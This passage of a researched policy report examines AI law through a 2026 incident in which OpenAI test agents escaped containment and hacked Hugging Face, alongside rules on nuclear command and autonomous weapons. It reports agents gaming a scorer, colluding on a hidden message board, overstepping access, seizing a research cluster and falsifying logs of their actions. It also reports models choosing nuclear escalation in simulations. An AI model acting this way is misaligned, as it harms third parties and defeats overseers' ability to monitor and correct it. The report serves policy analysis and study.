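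The Trump administration has tried to limit the state laws. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. As *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025) explains, the order creates an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also calls for federal legislation that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws.

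VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) point out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order does not itself preempt state laws. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a state law remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. SB 53 gives way where federal law preempts it, and it allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

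Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but could also affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The order tells the Secretary of Commerce to look especially for laws that compel disclosures in ways that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This threatens SB 53 more directly than it may appear, since most of that law's duties are to disclose information.

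Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* reported that many agencies appeared to have missed the order's deadlines, although the White House published its proposals for a federal law on 20 March 2026. The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The threat of litigation is therefore real, although that case concerns discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

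Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to submit their most advanced AI models for a government security review before release. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30 after concern that the original order could harm American competitiveness.

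The review is voluntary. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. A developer can decline the review, or take part and then release the model whatever the reviewers find. The federal government may learn of a danger before the public does, but it would need some other legal power to act on it, which several bills pending in Congress would supply.

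### Too weak or too costly

Many critics of the state laws think industry removed their most useful parts. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

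The retreat went beyond California. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, the leading state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. Transparency and liability partly depend on each other. A published safety framework could help an injured person show that a company had failed to take a precaution it had described, but without an effective penalty, compliance with the framework depends on public pressure.

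The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could be expensive to produce and expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 addresses part of this by letting developers redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the more a company redacts, the less outsiders can learn, so this protection also reduces the law's benefit.

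FREOPP, a free-market think tank, counted 1,561 AI-related bills in 45 states by March 2026 and expects most of them to make AI harder to build without making anyone safer. Companies must obey only the bills that become law. The bills cover every aspect of AI, and only a few concern catastrophic risk.

The dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine, bars states from excessively burdening trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk violating this doctrine because they impose costs far beyond the state that outweigh the benefits within it. Its publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

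Complying in several states probably costs less than this suggests, at least for laws on catastrophic risk. A company can use nearly the same framework in California and New York, and reporting every incident within New York's 72-hour limit would also meet California's 15-day limit. A catastrophe that California prevented would probably have harmed people in other states too, so those states would also benefit from its law.

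Some conservatives and centrists accept mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. Agreement has come most easily on the duties that interfere least with developers' work. Extending that agreement to audits, and then to a power to stop a model, would mean letting someone outside the company help decide whether the model runs.

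## The 2026 break-ins: what the law did when AI agents attacked

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. The attack, and smaller incidents that companies disclosed around the same time, are early evidence of how existing law deals with agents that act against their operators' intentions.

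### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign of trouble came on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work alone and without internet access. By 26 May one of them had reached the internet through the same service. A team inside OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, but the people who led the security response did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing.

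The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it puts on its public products. To prove success, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. On 8 July, stuck agents set up a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

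OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents did, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

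The hundreds of agents that attacked the company were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

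Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. For supporters of law-following AI, this is mixed evidence, because the agents could often tell that they lacked permission but many went ahead anyway.

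The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. The outside researchers could not establish why. The agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's network, where they took control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The company linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

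The California Attorney General's Office later gave a different account of the discovery. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

### Why SB 53 required no report

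At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The most relevant clause covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents had acted against its intentions for days without its knowledge, but they had not injured anyone. The law also requires a report of harm it counts as catastrophic, but the attack did not cause harm on that scale.

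*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that the legislature added this limit, the requirement of death or bodily injury, in the final amendments. Winshell found that lawmakers also weakened a duty to report hacking.

SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so California could have argued that the falsified records required a report, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.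 California would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The deputy director testified 16 days before the researchers published this finding.

A duty to report smaller failures might have mattered more than a report on the attack. If SB 53 had covered the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, its 15-day limit would have required a report by around the middle of June, about a month before the attack. The Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, but preparing a report would probably have brought the message board to the attention of the people who later missed it.

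The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower rule. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary theft of customer records, but less convincing when a developer's own agents escape, because officials have few other ways to learn how often this happens. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, complained there that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

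### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed. No other major AI developer had yet asked for changes, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

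The company defines the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party. The takeover seems at least as relevant to whether a company can control its models. The definition also would not clearly cover a model that copied its weights to a rented server. The proposal would have closed the gap that the July attack exposed, but it would have left out some failures that might precede a worse attack.

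OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for a duty on every developer. The duty would also bind its competitors, and OpenAI had already had to improve its monitoring. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one, and the request weakens the older objection that such duties are impractical, because OpenAI had once opposed the law.

### What the vetoed bill would have changed

State senator Scott Wiener thinks SB 1047, the forerunner of his SB 53, would have covered the attack. Besides its kill switch, the bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, and to hire outside auditors every year. An early version also placed duties on the cloud providers that supply computing power for training, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom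 that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in September 2024.

The model mainly responsible for the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. The attack therefore does not support the objection Newsom raised in his veto message, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Even so, small models may well turn out to be dangerous.

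Wiener told Mission Local that an incident could trigger SB 1047 through several "pathways". Even if the bill would have covered the attack, it might not have prevented it. A kill switch would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI was able to stop the test runs once it understood what was happening, but it did not notice in time.

Outside audits might have helped. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs, but not in the evaluations behind the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor who asked which tests ran without monitoring could have found the gap, though a yearly audit could have come too late. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, claims only that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory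 audits and on a duty to prevent such incidents.

Wiener has been less consistent than his recent statements suggest. Shortly after the attack became public, he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna prefers a federal regulator with authority over reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident.

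### Crimes and damages

If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, it would have been an ordinary police case. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the intrusion. He thought it would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and lead to indictments or sanctions.

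That act mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. A company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees, and running a test carelessly does not amount to intent. Prosecutors would therefore need to find someone who knew what the agents were doing and meant them to do it. The staff who saw forbidden internet access in late May knew much less than that.

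The same defence may be harder to use next time. A manager who restarts agents after watching them attack outsiders knows much more than OpenAI's managers knew in early July. A court would have to decide whether that knowledge amounts to intent, and its decision could matter more to individual engineers than any fine on their employer.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent would help OpenAI against a criminal charge but would be no defence to a negligence claim, which concerns care rather than intent.

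A negligence claim would also be easier than many others involving AI, because OpenAI has itself described a precaution it could have taken, the monitoring it used elsewhere. But the private loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Delangue has shown little hostility towards OpenAI, and the US chip company Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the victims do not sue, liability puts no pressure on the developer. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would make suing more worthwhile.

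### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Public officials first used general consumer law. In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). By October attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa and including Texas and Alabama, were seeking information about the hack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Several of these states have conservative governments, so concern about the incident extended beyond the states that have passed AI safety laws.

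The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters describes the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law, but it must connect the agents' behaviour to consumer harm or to something the company told consumers.

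California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title cites the general statutes behind these claims but not SB 53.

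The state also rejects the comparison with science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. This argument avoids the problem of intent, since the law can hold people responsible for a danger they should have foreseen. It also fits the facts fairly well, as OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

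In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit became public. If all developers share the problem, suing only one may seem unfair, but the law should arguably reach the others too.

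The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and refers to more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two entities would pay $400,000 in total. That is less than the daily cost of OpenAI's review of its past training data, which Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) put at more than $500,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each misled customer, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion.

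California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and the judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could be the most useful result for safety, because the judge could require monitoring or stronger isolation before future tests. That would amount to an ex ante rule for one company. But the state sued four months after the attack, by which time OpenAI had released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and a trial could take years.

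Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes a binding agreement that may give Bonta another tool. OpenAI signed it with him in 2025, when he cleared the company's corporate restructuring, and it requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement gives California unusual influence over OpenAI but doesn't cover developers that never needed the state's approval.

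A European case would face different obstacles. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers about three weeks after the attack, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so it probably fell outside the AI Act. The Commission would have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

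### Notice to the victims

Investigators found many other incidents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The complaint also refers to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

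By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected could take months. An organisation whose systems the agents entered in the spring might therefore learn of it only in the autumn, after the stolen data had spread or the agents had used the same weakness again.

Existing disclosure law is poorly suited to these break-ins. California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, which makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who will not confess. When the attacker is an AI developer's agent, the developer may have the best record of what happened, while the victim may not know about the break-in. SB 53 does not solve this problem, because its reports go to the state rather than to the victim. A law requiring developers to notify everyone whose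 systems their agents enter would be simple to write, but developers could give notice only after finding the intrusions in their own records.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers known to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment, according to KQED. Meta later disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* also names Google. METR documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

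The cases differ in seriousness. In one April test, a researcher told an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then found its own way to the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. A count of "incidents" that includes both this test and the attack on Hugging Face is a poor measure of the danger.

### Missing law or a security failure

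People who want more regulation can argue that the law was missing when it could have helped. No statute required OpenAI to monitor the test, to report the warning signs in May or to tell the public in July. The public knows about the message board because OpenAI chose to describe it. OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could examine, which excluded its earlier training incidents, its own investigation and its planned repairs, and it could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some editorial judgements to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again, whereas a public investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation.

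Defenders of the existing arrangements can point out that the victim stopped the attack, nobody died, and OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it. OpenAI then strengthened its isolation of test systems and delayed some training. On this view, the attack was a familiar kind of security failure, in which a company ran dangerous software in an environment that could not contain it. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this view. In the same test, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public product.

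The attack resulted from the agents' own conduct as well as from a security failure. Unlike ordinary malware, which does what its author wants, these agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them and persuaded each other to continue. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, so stronger isolation would have addressed only part of the problem. A statute that required only stronger isolation would depend on developers finding every weakness before their models did.

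On balance, existing law dealt with the aftermath of the break-ins better than with the danger. Officials could question OpenAI and then sue it under general consumer and nuisance law, without waiting for a new statute. But the evidence for the lawsuit came largely from the company. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the state's account is right, a less forthcoming company could have kept most of what happened secret.

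### From contained incidents to a catastrophe

Some conditions that made the July attack manageable might not hold in a catastrophe. The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, so ending their runs stopped them. Agents that had copied themselves elsewhere would have kept going. Lawsuits and subpoenas also depend on conditions that held in July, when the responsible company was solvent, identifiable and within reach of an American court, and the stolen data was limited.

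Speed would also be a problem. According to California, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, less than the 72 hours that New York will allow for reporting an incident and much less than SB 53's usual 15 days. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company itself would have to carry out any legal duty to stop agents that quickly, because no official could receive a report and reply in time.

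The incidents show that deployed safeguards and written instructions can fail together, and that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack that no person ordered. It is still unclear how likely such an attack is to become a disaster. If we treat the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged as 80 independent trials without a catastrophe, the rule of three discussed earlier gives an upper bound of about 3.8% on the chance of catastrophe in each. That range includes both negligible danger and danger far too great to accept. The trials were also not independent, since many probably involved related models and the same infrastructure. The next models will also have abilities that these agents lacked.

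## Rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Skynet could kill billions because the United States had given it control of nuclear missiles, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no weapons. The rules most relevant to the films are therefore those on who may launch such missiles and how far a machine may choose its own targets. Laws on civilian AI, including the EU's and California's, mostly leave these matters to governments and their armed forces.

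### Human control of nuclear weapons

In December 2024, Congress set a US policy on AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law on defence policy. Under the section, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how the weapons work or alter the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The section also upholds the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is a deliberate step by a person, such as turning a launch key, so a launch could not happen just because nobody intervened.

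Section 1638 is part of a statute but creates almost no enforceable duty. It is labelled a "sense of Congress" in its heading, the usual term for an opinion, and its statement of policy uses "should". It provides for no penalties or inspectors. Congress could still question officials about the policy or refuse money for a programme that ignored it. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* claims that the measure "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. That claim goes further than the text of the section, which Encode helped to draft.

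The section protects the human steps that carry out a president's decision, but it does much less to safeguard the information behind that decision. Encode itself explains that the policy lets the military use AI in early warning. If such a system wrongly reported incoming Russian missiles, the president could start a nuclear war even though people still performed every action the section protects. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear posture review was broader, because it promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. But the next administration can replace a posture review with its own policy.

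Section 1638 also would not have stopped Congress from funding Skynet, as it does in the second film, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier one.

In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey proposed a stricter rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes it as a bill to mandate human oversight. The bill would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select its target, using an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban binds officials, and Congress's auditors could have checked for breaches in any programme they had access to. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

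On 16 November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected their position with a provision in the US defence bill. The statement is not a treaty, so either country could abandon it without breaking a legal obligation, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check whether it has.

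*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that five other nuclear-armed states (Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have made similar promises in some form. That leaves Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states without such a promise.

Such promises are hard to check because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software that advises a general. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation, so states could not realistically enforce an arms control agreement if they deployed such models today. This is a good objection to rules about how a model behaves, but if the rule is that a person must turn a key, inspectors could in principle examine the launch mechanism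 without understanding the model. The obstacle then is political, since a nuclear power is unlikely to let foreigners study how it launches its missiles.

### Existing rules on autonomous weapons

Most autonomous weapons are far more limited than Skynet. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) defines them as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention after a person activates them. They do not have to use AI. They rely on sensors and a target description set in advance, so the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. With a remotely piloted drone, the pilot may make every decision about which targets to select and attack.

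International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already binds states that use autonomous weapons. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and may attack only military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

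Suppose a weapon identifies a truck beside a school as a rocket launcher with 95% confidence. To decide whether an attack would be lawful, someone still has to judge how much destroying the launcher would achieve at that moment and how many children may be in the building. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make assessments this complex.

Courts can try commanders who break these rules, but the rules govern how people fight and do little to keep a machine under control. Skynet's attack would have violated the rule of distinction on an enormous scale, but no commander ordered it. A prosecutor would have to show that the officials who gave Skynet control of the missiles were culpable, which raises the same problem of intent as the attack on Hugging Face.

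The Pentagon issued its own rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than a human-in-the-loop rule, under which a person must approve each attack. Officials could consider it appropriate for a person to choose the area and type of target and leave the rest to the weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

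The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress and does most of the checking itself. Under the 2023 text, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, a situation like the one in which the general in the third film activates Skynet. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, so the directive was evidently still in use when Congress wrote that act.

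### The UN talks on a treaty

States have discussed specific rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Before the treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

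Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the conference to start negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that the final talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November.

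The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains. This decision adds no limit on any weapon for now. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for an instrument. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, but it would not bind the armies most able to build something like Skynet.

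The treaty that the Red Cross wants would cover only part of the films' plot. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, which describes the Terminator robots well. But if it were adopted as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, it would probably not cover nuclear command, because that convention deals only with conventional weapons. In the second film, a nuclear war kills three billion people.

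### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to bar the Pentagon by contract from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded access for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted it from certain military contracts.

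In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against a critic. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting under a different statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

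The conservative outlet PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the appeals court applied a broader statute, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, regardless of intent. The majority accepted that commanders could reasonably worry that Claude would refuse or otherwise fail to do a lawful task when needed. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. A dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

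Under the appeals court's reading, a developer can refuse to sell its model for a particular use, but the government may then exclude the company and buy from a competitor. The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected officials should decide how the country defends itself. A company can also drop its limits at any time, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. But "any lawful purpose" rules out only what the law prohibits, and no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main limit on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon itself can change.

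A law-following AI that refuses unlawful orders will probably refuse some lawful ones by mistake, and after the ruling, the military could cite those refusals as a security risk.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

To study how language models make military decisions, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models this way, running each ten times in a neutral situation, ten times after an invasion, and ten times after a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

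GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulation across the eight countries. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and one of its outputs included the justification "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers also found sudden escalations with no reliably predictable pattern, which makes it hard to write a rule about when such a model is safe to use.

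In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Payne used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating further than the model had chosen.

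In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it. The models could also make concessions or surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have considered it cautious.

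These figures do not measure how often a model would start a nuclear war in real use. Payne's game gave territory to the side that escalated further, and a side with enough territory won, so restraint was often a losing strategy. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

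Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, found much lower rates when they asked for a single decision. They had eight models advise real nuclear-armed countries in 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike, but fewer than 2% recommended a strike. On average, the models recommended a threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

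Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players moving each turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The incentives in Payne's game probably explain much of the rest of the gap.

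The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A general who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

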